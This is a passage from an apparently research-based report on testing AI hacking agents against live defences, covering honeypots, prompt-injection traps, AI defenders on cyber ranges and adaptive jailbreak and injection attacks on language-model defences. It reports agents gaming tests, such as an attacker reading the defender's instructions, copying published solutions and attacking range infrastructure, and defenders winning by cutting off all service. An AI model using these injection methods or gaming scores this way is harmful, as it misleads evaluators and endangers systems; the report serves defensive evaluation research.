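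Agents that used Claude models never gave up a key. In the logs, the models recognised the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused. Another agent, Strix, could not have sent the key whatever its model believed, because its hacking tools ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that had no access to the key.

A defender may want to identify the attacking model without taking anything from the attacker's machine. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built fake services that an agent could use only after giving information such as its model's name or a written reason for its request. The agents often gave a false name first, so the researchers combined a simple rule for choosing among the names with an analysis of writing style. On two of the services, this method correctly identified which of 15 models was attacking in at least 90% of runs. A separate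 service identified which of four harnesses the agent was using in 92% of runs.

Agents told to lie about their identity gave the false name in 92% of runs, but their writing style still identified the model 77% of the time, compared with 81% without the instruction.

Evaluators already know which model they are testing, so they have little need for this kind of identification. They could still use such services to measure how much an agent reveals about itself. Break-in scores don't measure this, but it matters to an attacker who wants to remain anonymous.

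### Do newer models resist these attacks?

One objection to these targets is that they rely on prompt injection, a weakness that developers are fixing. If models learn to ignore it, evaluators could spend months building traps that no longer work.

Good evidence supports part of this objection. In the Shibboleth study, Pasquini and colleagues compared their fake service with a published prompt injection that asked agents to identify themselves. The injection obtained a true name in 0 of 30 runs, and every agent that received it recognised it as an injection. Many then concluded that the machine was a honeypot, so the injection also revealed the defender's presence. Adding prompt injection to other techniques generally made those techniques less effective even against the 2024 models that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested, because the models or their providers noticed the manipulation.

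Other kinds of fixed traps have also become somewhat less effective. Wang and colleagues tested 13 fixed traps on six models before building AgentSnare, and the traps affected less than a fifth of the agents' steps on average.

Agents that resist prompt injection can still be deceived. The fake service that required a model name as part of its normal operation obtained the true name in 14 of 15 runs, from the same five models that had never given it in response to the injection. The service gave the agents no suspicious instruction to reject, and they had to provide the name to get what they wanted. Tracebit's false report similarly gave agents a plausible reason to leave real targets alone.

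Prompt injection also remains a problem when the attacker can adapt. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used groups of cooperating agents to search for injections that worked, and found that even the most robust models were vulnerable to the strongest searches. A model's resistance to a published injection is therefore weak evidence that it would resist a new one.

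Fixed traps had little effect in the AgentSnare study but a large one in Tracebit's, although both used recent models. The different settings probably explain much of this. In AgentSnare's tests, an agent attacked one web application and could quickly check whether a trap led anywhere. Tracebit's agents had to choose among many resources in a cloud account, and a single false report could discourage them from trying several real targets.

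More capable models seem harder to deceive. Tracebit reports this, and Astra's 8 successes in 10 runs are consistent with it. Tracebit also expects its research to end up in future models' training data. Any particular trap should therefore become less informative over time, as a published CTF task does, and evaluators would need new traps and current models for each round of tests. Even GPT-5.6 Cyber, a recent model from the same developer as Astra, succeeded in none of its 10 runs, which shows that the problem was still far from solved in October 2026.

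### Hacking back

An evaluator who owns both the target and the attacking machine can authorise anything that happens between them. In the Mantis experiments, the attacking agents ran on virtual machines with no internet access except essential secure connections, so a successful counterstrike reached only a computer the researchers controlled. An evaluator can also give the agent worthless credentials in case it sends them to the target.

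A company under attack has no such authority over the attacker's computer. Breaking into that computer in response is called hacking back, and laws against unauthorised access, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally make no exception for victims who retaliate. The Mantis paper acknowledges the legal and ethical problems and confines the method to controlled experiments. The Shibboleth paper (Pasquini and colleagues) says that methods that compromise the attacker's machine are not generally applicable, because they can count as hacking back.

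The other kinds of response raise fewer problems. A false document or a slow service stays on the defender's own network and affects only visitors who choose to interact with it. AgentTrap is a harder case because the agent sends its key voluntarily, but only because the defender has deceived it. Using the key to enter the attacker's account would be a further step. Whether obtaining the key is lawful could depend on the country and on how the defender uses it.

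Hacking back can also harm the wrong party. Attackers often work through computers they have already broken into, so the machine running the agent may belong to another victim. It may also belong to an AI developer. A counterstrike against one of the models that reached real systems during security evaluations could have damaged the computers of a company that had not meant to attack anyone.

Counterstrikes are also less useful to test in a capability evaluation than the other responses. Strix resisted AgentTrap because of where its tools ran, and an attacker can add a sandbox to almost any agent. A test that tries to reach the agent's machine therefore measures the harness as much as the model. Every model might pass in a well-isolated harness, even if the same models would expose their keys in a poorly isolated one.

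## Cyber ranges with live defenders

People practised defending networks against live attackers long before AI agents could take part. The organisers learned to score these exercises in ways that later experiments with AI defenders mostly left out, which makes some of the experiments' most striking results hard to interpret.

### Lessons from earlier exercises

In an attack-and-defence CTF, every team runs its own copy of the same vulnerable services and fixes it while attacking the other teams' copies. The organisers' software regularly tests each service by using it as an ordinary user would. A team loses points if its service has stopped working, even if nobody has broken into it.

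DARPA, the US military's research agency, applied similar rules to machines in its Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016 with a final between seven automated systems. The systems found weaknesses, patched their own programs and attacked their rivals' programs without human help. DARPA multiplied a program's security score by its availability score, so a program that no longer worked earned nothing.

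Locked Shields is a yearly exercise for human teams, organised by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. Blue teams defend the systems of a fictional country against a red team of attackers and have to keep their services running throughout. A white team runs the exercise.

Without a rule about availability, the best defence is to unplug everything. Suppose a network has n services. Let sᵢ be 1 if service i stays secure and 0 if the attacker breaks into it, and let aᵢ be the share of the referee's visits on which the service works. A simple score for the defender is then

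(a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ) ÷ n.

A defender who keeps all ten of its services running but loses two to the attacker scores 80%. One who blocks all traffic loses none to the attacker but scores zero, because no service is available. If the referee ignored availability, the second defender would win by 100% to 80%.

The referee's visits have to look like ordinary use. Otherwise the defender could let the referee in and block everyone else.

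Availability matters even to an evaluator who only wants to measure the attacker. No model can break into a machine it can't reach, so every model scores zero on an unplugged network. That score is also a poor measure of the danger to a real company, which has to give customers and staff access.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that put AI agents into attack-and-defence CTFs and found no statistically significant difference between how well they attacked and how well they defended. The study used a commercial platform that has since closed, so nobody can repeat it. These CTFs also involve few machines, which is why Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues moved on to cyber ranges.

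### Adding AI defenders to a range

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the same attacker on the same networks with an AI defender and, as a control, without one. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended run. It started with an entry point and had to discover the rest of the network. The defender started with a plan of the network, the administrator passwords and access to the monitoring tools. It checked the logs at intervals and could add firewall rules, stop programs, change passwords, isolate machines or set up decoys.

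The researchers tried Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini as defenders. Alias2-mini is much smaller and is designed to run on a customer's own computers. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini. Others work for CYBER RANGES, which sells cyber exercises and supplied two of the networks. The researchers declared no competing interests, although both companies sell products that the results could promote.

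The first comparison used two networks from MHBench, an open-source platform, and limited each run to one hour. The researchers placed defenders on one important machine, on every machine separately, or on a central machine with administrative control of all the others. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured.

| Network | No defender | One machine defended | A defender on every machine | One central defender |
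|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Defending one machine achieved little because other machines had the same weakness. On the small network, the attacker entered through the second web server. On the large network, the researchers tried the single defender in three positions, one of them in a part of the network that the attacker never reached.

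The attacker took 20 of 30 flags against that badly placed defender, the same number it took in the control run with no defender. The paper credits the defender with preventing 33% of flag captures, but that figure consists of the ten flags that the attacker also missed in the control run.

The central defender was also much cheaper than a separate defender on every machine. With Opus 4.6 defending the large network, it cost $1.31 per run, compared with $63 for the 30 separate defenders.

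#### Winning by blocking everything

The zeros on the large network overstate the defenders' success. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the defenders set every machine's firewall to refuse connections by default, "rendering every server unreachable". They did this with both models and with both ways of covering the whole network. The study scored flags and compromised machines but not availability, so these runs counted as complete successes. Under DARPA's rules, the same runs would have earned nothing while the servers were unreachable.

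For a real company, disconnecting a payroll server for an hour during an attack could be a good decision, but disconnecting an online shop for a week could cost more than the attack would have. An availability score lets the evaluator distinguish these cases.

The defenders also did most of their work before there was anything to respond to. On the small network, the central defender secured all six machines within three minutes, whereas an attacker facing no defender took 29 minutes to capture its first flag. This is hardening rather than live defence, and a short script might have done the same without an AI model. Ghifiardi's experiment with decoys included a hardened condition for this reason. An equivalent control here would apply the defender's changes, remove the defender and then start the attack. If the attacker still captured nothing, the defender's ability to watch and react would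 have made no measurable difference.

### A slower attack on a company network

The two networks from CYBER RANGES were larger and more realistic. One simulated a technology company with about 20 machines, including a Windows domain (a group of centrally managed computers and accounts). The researchers gave the defender a 30-minute head start and counted how many machines the attacker gained full control of.

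Without a defender, the attacker took 4 hours 11 minutes to compromise 11 of the 13 machines it discovered. It exploited no software flaws, using only default passwords, reused passwords and legitimate administrative tools. With Opus 4.6 defending, it compromised 45% fewer machines (6) and took about three times as long (12 hours 9 minutes).

The drop from 11 compromised machines to 6 is weak evidence that the defender helped, because the 11 comes from the attacker's better of two undefended runs. In the other undefended run, the attacker took 6 machines in 5 hours 4 minutes, the same number as in the defended run. Some workstations crashed during that second undefended run, which may have lowered its total. Even so, the two undefended runs differed by 5 machines, as much as the reduction attributed to the defender.

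The threefold delay also needs qualification, because much of the 12 hours came after the decisive step. In the defended run, the attacker copied the domain's stored password data at about hour 4.5, and it still gained control of the domain. When alias2-mini defended the same network, the attacker copied this data after 1 hour 44 minutes. The stronger defender may therefore have delayed the copying by two or three hours, which could be long enough for a human team to intervene.

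The defender's actions helped the attacker win. The defender changed all the domain's passwords but left a factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system and found records of the defender's commands, which included a new administrator password. Passive scores can serve as an upper bound only if adding a defence never makes the attack easier, and this defender's actions partly violated that condition.

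alias2-mini did worse. It noticed suspicious activity after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. (The paper calls this ten times faster, but its figures imply six.) However, it did not change the domain passwords, and at hour 4 it locked itself out of its own machine while trying to secure it. The attacker took 11 machines in 4 hours 45 minutes, almost the same result as without a defender.

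This run doesn't fit the paper's headline claim that defenders reduced attacker success to between 0% and 55%, which describes only the better defenders tested. The 55% is the stronger defender's result on this network, 6 machines instead of 11. On the same scale, the attacker's success was 100% against alias2-mini, 67% on the small MHBench network with one machine defended, and between 90% and 105% on the large one.

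### A military network that was already hard

The other CYBER RANGES network simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency, with about 15 machines in separate, protected sections. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the attacker compromised 16 machines, including some beyond the original plan, when there was no defender, and none when there was one. But the attack on the undefended network took about 48 hours over several sessions, while the defended runs ended within seven hours.

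| Condition | Length of session | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|
| No defender | 4 h 10 min | 3 |
| No defender | 11 h 24 min | 8 |
| No defender | 10 h 5 min | 3 |
| No defender | 22 h 18 min | 16 |
| Opus 4.6 defending | 6 h 53 min | 0 |
| alias2-mini defending | 4 h 39 min | 0 |

The fairest comparison is with the undefended session of 4 hours 10 minutes, in which the attacker took only three firewalls. By that comparison, the defense appears to have protected three machines rather than sixteen. The researchers stopped the defended runs because the attacker had gone inactive or was repeating itself, so more time might not have helped. But the undefended attacker had needed several sessions to make real progress.

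Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked its address at the firewalls and on the mail servers 16 minutes later. The attacker then spent six hours trying to get around the block and failed. But it had only one machine to attack from, while a criminal could rent another server and return from a new address. Roh and colleagues' test of moving attackers to a copy had the same limitation. A range could test how long a block holds by giving the attacker several machines in different places.

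alias2-mini contributed almost nothing to its own victory. It put firewall rules on its own computer instead of the ones it was protecting, and watched the internal network while the attack took place on the outer one. It never detected the attacker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the result mainly to strong passwords, limits on login attempts and other protections that were already there.

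This makes the alias2-mini run, in effect, an accidental control. With an ineffective defender, the attacker took no machines in 4 hours 39 minutes, and with no defender it took three in 4 hours 10 minutes. That difference is as large as the one between having no defender and having Opus 4.6. So although Opus 4.6 detected and blocked the attacker, according to the logs, it may not have saved any machines.

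#### The referee's other job

A referee also has to check how each side won. In one run during development, the attacker ran on the same computer that held the defender's files and read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords. The researchers then put the two agents on separate machines. On another range, an agent appeared to capture 19 of 27 flags, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14. Blocked attackers also targeted the range's own infrastructure until their instructions forbade it.

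All of these would have distorted the results if nobody had read the logs. Scoring by flags alone would have counted the stolen instructions as hacking skill and the published solutions as progress.

### Twenty more runs on two networks

Two months later, many of the same researchers used the company and military networks again to test whether AI agents could imitate five known hacking groups well enough to mislead investigators (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026, *Synthetic APTs*). They ran Opus 4.6 once as each group on each network against each defender model, for 20 runs in total. The defender again started 30 minutes early, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours.

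Balassone and colleagues report that the attackers compromised the company network in all ten runs, and that all ten runs on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. They conclude that the network's layout decided the outcome, not the choice of defender or hacking group. The table combines these runs with those from April and shows how many machines the attacker took in each run.

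| Defender | Company network | Military network |
|---|---|---|
| None, April | 6, 11 | 3, 3, 8, 16 |
| alias2-mini, April | 11 | 0 |
| alias2-mini, June | 6, 10, 10, 11, 12 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 |
| Opus 4.6, April | 6 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6, June | 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The military network had both a more divided layout and stronger passwords in every run, so the twenty runs on the two networks can't show which protection explains the clear difference between them. The April paper emphasised the passwords when it explained alias2-mini's success, whereas the June paper emphasises the layout. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to change one protection at a time, for example by putting weak passwords on the divided network.

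The choice of defender did matter on the company network. The attackers took an average of 9.8 machines when alias2-mini defended and 4.6 when Opus 4.6 did, and all five imitated groups did better against alias2-mini. The 9.8 average is close to what the attacker achieved with no defender in its better April run. Opus 4.6 probably limited the damage and alias2-mini probably did little, but the June study had no undefended runs to confirm this.

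Sorting the runs into wins and losses hid this difference. Balassone and colleagues define a compromise as control of the domain or of at least three machines reached by moving through the network. In one company run, Opus 4.6 confined the attacker to two firewalls, which meets neither condition, but they count the run as a compromise. In one run on the military network, the attacker took two machines, but they count the run as defended because the attacker succeeded only after the defender's session had ended. The ten-ten split therefore depends partly on how they classified borderline cases.

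#### Detection without a useful response

The defender on the company network did not always stop the attack, although the 32-step example assumed that a response to an alarm would stop it. The fastest detection in the June study took eight minutes, and the attacker in that run still went on to take over all 12 machines, including the defender's own. In three of the ten company runs, the defender never detected the attacker.

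Preparation helped the defenders more than speed. Balassone and colleagues found that the most effective action was changing the default passwords on security tools before the attack. In eight of the ten company runs, the attackers used a default password to log in to the defender's management software, then controlled other machines through it. A scan for unusual network traffic would have trouble detecting this because the commands travel through a trusted system.

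Some defenders made things worse. One left a readable password on a workstation it was securing, and the attacker found and used the password. Others locked themselves out, as alias2-mini had done in April. Availability checks would record the services that such mistakes break, and a log of the defender's changes would help the evaluator distinguish the attacker's skill from the defender's errors.

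The attackers were noisy throughout. In April they were instructed to work slowly and quietly and to blend in with normal traffic, but they still scanned widely and tried thousands of passwords. StealthBench left open how much better a model would do if told to avoid detection. In this harness, the instruction alone did not make Opus 4.6 quiet. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think their tests probably overestimate how well the defenders would detect a quieter attacker.

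#### Choosing a range that can reveal an effect

A defender's effect is hard to measure when the attacker rarely succeeds even without one. If the attacker succeeds in 5% of undefended runs within the time limit, even a perfect defender can lower that rate by only five percentage points. An evaluator would need roughly 160 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. If the attacker instead succeeds in 90% of undefended runs and the defender cuts this to 45%, about 20 runs in each condition are enough.

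This is why the military network was poorly suited to measuring defenders within a five-and-a-half-hour limit. A range can be too hard for measuring defenders, just as a saturated range is too easy for comparing attackers. Evaluators should first measure how often the attacker succeeds without a defender, then use the same time limit for both conditions. They could also record how many machines the attacker has taken after each hour, so that runs of different lengths can be compared.

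### Keeping the defender constant

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will resist saturation, because attackers and defenders benefit from the same improvements in AI models. This is plausible, but if both sides improve equally, the attacker's score stays the same even as the attacker becomes much more dangerous to any organisation that has not upgraded its defences.

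An evaluator who wants to compare models over time needs at least one defender that doesn't change. In the June results, replacing Opus 4.6 with alias2-mini as the defender roughly doubled the number of machines the same attacker took. The fixed defender should keep the same model, instructions, passwords and head start. An open-weight model suits this role because evaluators can keep a copy, whereas a company can withdraw a model that it offers only through its own servers.

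A fixed defender will eventually be too weak to challenge new attackers, so evaluators would also need to test against a current one. The score against the fixed defender would show how the attacker had improved, and the score against the current one would show whether defenders had kept up.

Variation in an AI defender's performance is easier to measure than variation in a human team's. RAND warned that the results of defended tests depend on the defenders' skill, and human teams get tired, learn the range and change jobs. An AI defender's decisions also vary from run to run, but an evaluator can run it dozens of times to see how much. The April study reports only one defended run for most combinations of network and defender, so readers can't separate the defender's typical performance from luck.

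### An open benchmark with some defences

Researchers outside these companies can run defended tests on *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark from Fudan University. It has eight ranges with 156 machines in total, plus a separate set of web applications. Agents have 500 steps and two hours to enter each range through an exposed service and take over as many machines as they can.

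Some ranges include defences. Antivirus software blocks common attack programs or deletes suspicious files, and honeypots serve as decoys for careless intruders. Some machines restart periodically, so an agent has to find a way to keep its access. In some ranges, an AI agent acts as a defender and reacts to noisy scans and repeated failed logins.

GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, did best of the six systems tested, completing an average of 31.7% of the tasks inside the ranges. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 15.0%. The researchers excluded the 12 runs in which Opus 4.7 refused to continue. Tracebit also excluded refusals in its October study.

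The agents handled antivirus software better than honeypots. When the software deleted one of their files, they could alter the file and quickly regain access. But they repeatedly touched honeypots, leaving warnings in the logs. Trying to evade antivirus software gives an agent immediate feedback because the attack either works or doesn't, whereas touching a honeypot may have no visible consequence for the agent to learn from.

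The agents' instructions probably contributed to the noise. Agents were told to "iterate aggressively" and that taking many machines usually scored better than fully controlling one. They were also warned not to spend equal effort on hardened or decoy entry points. An agent that scanned everything was therefore following its instructions, and touching a honeypot did not directly reduce its score. The benchmark is good evidence that agents behave this way when noise is not penalized, but weaker evidence of what they would do if it were.

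Liu and colleagues did not compare the same ranges with and without defences, so their scores don't measure how much any defence helped. The count of 113 "decoys" among the 156 machines can also mislead, because it includes ordinary supporting machines outside the planned attack route as well as honeypots designed to catch intruders.

Liu and colleagues found that agents wasted many steps on the ordinary machines, which had no exploitable weakness, and that this considerably slowed their attacks. This supports the suspicion from the Tularosa study that decoys delay attackers partly by adding more places to look. Because the benchmark is public, other researchers could test this directly by running the same agents on one range with honeypots, with the same number of secure ordinary machines, and with neither.

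### Defences in government tests

AISI has been moving towards defended ranges since at least February 2025, when Ghanem said in a talk that defensive tools were part of the institute's approach to building ranges. In the spring of 2026, after Mythos Preview had finished both of AISI's undefended ranges, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that the institute was already building harder tests with active defences. In July, however, AISI reported that its ranges still had the gaps it had described in April.

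AISI got some experience of a defended environment by having agents look for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems. Over two weeks, the agents helped staff find several real configuration mistakes, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This was more realistic than a purpose-built range because nobody had planted the mistakes. But the aim was to find and fix weaknesses, so the exercise doesn't show whether the models could have reached a harmful objective while a security team tried to stop them.

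AISI built Zero Energy and its other new ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The two Astra models succeeded in every attempt despite Zero Energy's automated protection, so removing it might have made their attacks faster or cheaper but could not have raised their success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but it might have succeeded without the protection.

Zero Energy is now too easy to rank the Astra models, but it could be a good place to measure the effect of a live defender. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs there, which provides a baseline without human or AI responders. If a defender reduced this to 6 in 12 under the same conditions, the drop would be unlikely to be due to chance. At the median cost of $168 per run, 12 attack runs would cost about $2,000. A typical attack takes 15 hours, which would give the defender plenty of time to act.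 AISI would first have to add simulated users, because the range has no real ones and a defender could otherwise win by disconnecting it.

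## What changes when attacker and defender adapt to each other

A live defender responds to one attack as it happens, but over months, attackers and defenders also learn each other's methods and change their own. An adaptive evaluation imitates this by telling one side how the other works and letting it adjust. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI models, have run such tests for years. Their main lesson is that a defence looks stronger than it is if testers try only attacks that weren't designed to defeat it.

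### How the lesson emerged

An attacker can make an image classifier give a wrong answer by slightly altering the image. The altered image is called an adversarial example. To find an alteration that works, the attacker usually calculates the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error, and then changes the pixels step by step to increase that error.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, for instance by adding a processing step that has no gradient. This stopped the standard attack, but the classifier could still make the same mistakes. The researchers replaced that step with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient, then used the result to attack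 the original classifier. This and similar methods broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. One of the two remaining defences, which trained the classifier on adversarial examples, still got 47% of images right under attack.

Almost no papers on defences included adaptive tests in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all 13 recent defences they tested, although almost all had passed an adaptive test by their own designers. The designers had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks but aimed them at the parts each defence depended on.

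Athalye and colleagues also point out that an attacker with more knowledge or power should do at least as well as one with less, so if the stronger attacker does worse, the attack is probably faulty. The same reasoning applies to hacking agents. A sensible attacker would drop a warning from the prompt if it did more harm than good, so the excessive suspicion of Ayzenshteyn and colleagues' warned agent reflects the prompt more than the strength of the traps.

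### Adaptive attacks on language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had tested against fixed lists of known attacks or general attack software with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack to suit each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

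Two of the defences emphasise the user's real task to keep the model focused on it. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist known injections, adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. They also got past the most resistant of four filters 71% of the time.

A defence called MELON relies on a check that the attacker is not meant to know about. An automated search beat it 76% of the time without knowing about the check and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it, so most of the attack's success came from persistent searching. An evaluator who describes a defence to an agent but gives the agent only one attempt is therefore running only part of an adaptive test.

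*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested whether attackers benefit from learning from earlier attempts, beyond having more chances to succeed. Language models attacked other models in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds, and the attacker saw the reply to each attempt before making the next. Attackers succeeded in at most 1% of contests in the first round. By the fifteenth, they had succeeded in 8% to 17%, depending on the defending model. Extra attempts could explain some of that rise, so in three scenarios the researchers compared attackers that remembered their earlier attempts with attackers that did not, giving both 15 attempts. The attackers with memory won 13 of 36 contests, and those without it won none.

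Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. Automation has since become possible. In 2025 people still did better than automated search. On a selection of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, human contestants together succeeded every time, and the search succeeded 69% of the time. By July 2026 OpenAI had trained a model, GPT-Red, to write prompt injections by having it attack a group of models that were learning to resist it. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues report in *GPT-Red* (2026) that the model succeeded far more often than human testers on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest. They add that people may still find kinds of attack that the model would not try.

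In GPT-Red's training, attackers that trained against a defender that never changed became better at beating that defender but did worse against others, and they were more likely to rely on a single kind of attack. Traps that an evaluator has tuned against one model, or an agent that a developer has tuned on one cyber range, could be narrow in the same way.

### Comparing success rates when both sides can choose

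In these studies, a model tries to resist hostile text written by an outsider. When the target counterattacks, the network's owner writes that text and the offensive agent has to resist it. Adaptation can distort a test in either direction. The test probably overstates how well a trap protects a network if the trap is new to the agents, and probably overstates how well the agent resists manipulation if the traps are old and well known. For a developer deciding whether a model is dangerous, overstating the protection is the worse mistake, because it makes a dangerous model look safe.

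Let S(a, d) be the probability that attacker a reaches the objective against defence d, on the same network and with the same limits on time and money. An evaluator could report any of these quantities:

- S(a₀, d₀), one agent's success against one fixed defence
- min_d S(a₀, d), the same agent's success against whichever defence works best against it
- min_d max_a S(a, d), the success rate when the defender chooses a defence and the attacker then chooses the best agent for beating it
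- max_a min_d S(a, d), the success rate when the attacker chooses an agent and the defender then responds

Most published results for hacking agents are of the form S(a₀, d₀), the success rate of one fixed attacker against one fixed defence. The minimum over d is more demanding, but it makes sense only if every defence keeps the network's services running, since a defender could otherwise bring it to zero by unplugging everything. It is also easy to underestimate. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 50% against each of five defences, and a tester runs it ten times against each. The lowest of the five scores will average about 32%, purely by chance. The tester can avoid this bias by picking the defence with the lowest score and testing the agent against it again with new runs.

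#### An example with decoys

The numbers in this table are invented. They show how often two agents reach their objective, one that has no information about decoys and one that expects them.

| Agent (invented figures) | No decoys | Decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 90% | 20% |
| Aware | 85% | 70% |

If attackers can choose between the unaware and the aware agent, decoys reduce their success rate by 20 percentage points. Without decoys, an attacker would use the unaware agent and succeed 90% of the time. With decoys, the attacker would switch to the aware agent and succeed 70% of the time. A study that used only the unaware agent would find a reduction of 70 points, and one that used only the aware agent would find 15.

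Here the defender does best with decoys and the attacker does best with the aware agent, whichever of them chooses first.

An agent aware of possible decoys succeeds five percentage points less often on networks without them, because it spends time doubting real targets. If a share q of networks have decoys, the unaware agent succeeds in 90 − 70q per cent of attacks and the aware agent in 85 − 15q per cent. These rates are equal when q is 1/11, so an attacker who can't tell which networks have decoys does better by preparing for them once more than about 9% of networks have them. This caution also makes networks without decoys slightly safer.

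#### When the order matters

Some defences might work better against an agent that expects deception. Tracebit's false report, which described real targets as canaries, may be an example, because an agent that expects canaries has more reason to believe it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a defender can use either decoys or false warnings of this kind.

| Agent (invented figures) | Decoys | False warnings |
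|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 20% | 80% |
| Aware | 70% | 30% |

If the defender chooses first, its better choice is decoys, and the attacker responds with the aware agent and succeeds 70% of the time. If the attacker chooses first, its better choice is still the aware agent, but the defender responds with false warnings and the attacker's success rate falls to 30%. If neither side knows the other's choice, the defender can limit the attacker's success rate to 50% by picking one of the two defences at random.

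The same two agents and two defences can therefore produce a score of 30% or 70%, depending on which side adapted last, so a published score needs to include that information.

### Agents that expect deception

*Rouxii*, a September 2026 study, found that agents with instructions about deception identified honeypots in 97% of cases, compared with 19% for otherwise identical agents without those instructions. The instructed agents also mistook a real login service for a honeypot less often, in 1 of 142 cases instead of 7.

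The Mantis experiments and the test on 11 CTF machines both used agents that had not been told to expect these defences, so their results are weak evidence about a prepared attacker. The results still apply to criminals who run a public agent without changing it. But adding a page of instructions takes an attacker almost no effort, so the large effects in those studies could shrink quickly once the defences become common.

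The 97% figure comes from a study of honeypot software that is widely available and that other researchers had already described in detail. A decoy built for a single network has no published description, so agents would probably recognise it less often. The study also measured recognition rather than break-ins to real systems, and models in other tests often recognised a trap and attacked it anyway.

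*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) measured whether recognising honeypots helps an agent reach real machines. The network had 12 real machines and 8 honeypots, and the agent had between $1 and $5 to spend on its language model. One version of the agent estimated how likely each machine was to be real and spent its budget accordingly. The others chose machines at random or divided the budget equally.

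With $1, each of the three versions broke into one real machine in three runs. With $5, the honeypot-aware version broke into 11 in three runs, compared with 9 for equal spending and 7 for random choice. The agent could break into only four of the real machines, so the maximum over three runs was 12.

A difference of two machines over three runs could easily be luck. The aware version also considered how serious each machine's weakness was, so the comparison does not isolate the value of spotting honeypots. And the researchers had set up the network so that honeypots were easy to identify once the agent was inside. The result at $1 still shows why awareness may not help an attacker who can afford only one or two serious attempts.

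#### How much the agent should know

An agent with a complete list of the decoys could avoid them, which would make the test pointless. In adversarial machine learning, Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know everything about a defence except the random choices it makes during the test. A sensible equivalent for a cyber range is to tell the agent which kinds of decoy the network uses but not which files or machines are decoys. A real attacker could learn this from a product manual, as the red team in the Tularosa pilot did.

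The agent also needs time to use what it knows. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) let an agent improve itself on one set of easy CTF tasks and then tested it on others. The agent had eight hours on one high-end graphics processor and no outside help, and its success rate rose by more than 40% relative to the starting point. An evaluator could do the same with decoys by giving the agent a practice network and a fixed budget for improvement, then testing it on a new network.

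The defence has to remain usable throughout. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test in which the attacker knows the defence's policy and the tester also measures how much useful work the protected system does compared with an unprotected one. In a cyber range, an availability score would serve the same purpose.

### Would published traps become another fixed benchmark?

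Published traps would probably become less useful, as published CTF tasks do. This happened recently with prompt injections. GPT-5.6 resists every attack in a published set of human-written injections from the 2025 contest, so that set can't show whether its successors are better. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same contest's scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded against GPT-5.6.

The 4% figure comes from testing GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, whose attacks OpenAI had already used to train the model. GPT-Red had not adapted to the finished version of GPT-5.6, and an attacker that trained against that version might do considerably better. Resisting injected instructions also would not protect a model from false documents like those in Tracebit's tests.

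Fixed sets can also be unfair between models. Jain and colleagues recorded the messages from 62 successful attacks and replayed them. The recordings worked in 67% of trials against the model the attacker had beaten, but only 12% against the other two. If an evaluator developed traps against one company's model and used them to compare several, that model would look unusually easy to fool.

The replays also show that a recorded attack is a poor substitute for a live attacker, because attackers in the original contests adjusted each message to the last reply and a recording can't. A fake service that responds to what an agent does, like AgentSnare, should therefore stay effective longer than a planted document.

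Testers should keep old traps when they add new ones, because an agent that has learned to handle the new traps may still fall for the old ones. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) applied this principle to Core War, a game in which small programs fight for control of a simulated computer. A language model evolved each new program to beat all the earlier ones, and separate runs moved towards similar, general-purpose strategies. This is encouraging for testers who want to measure general skill, although Core War is far simpler than a company network.

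### Do AI defenders keep a test hard?

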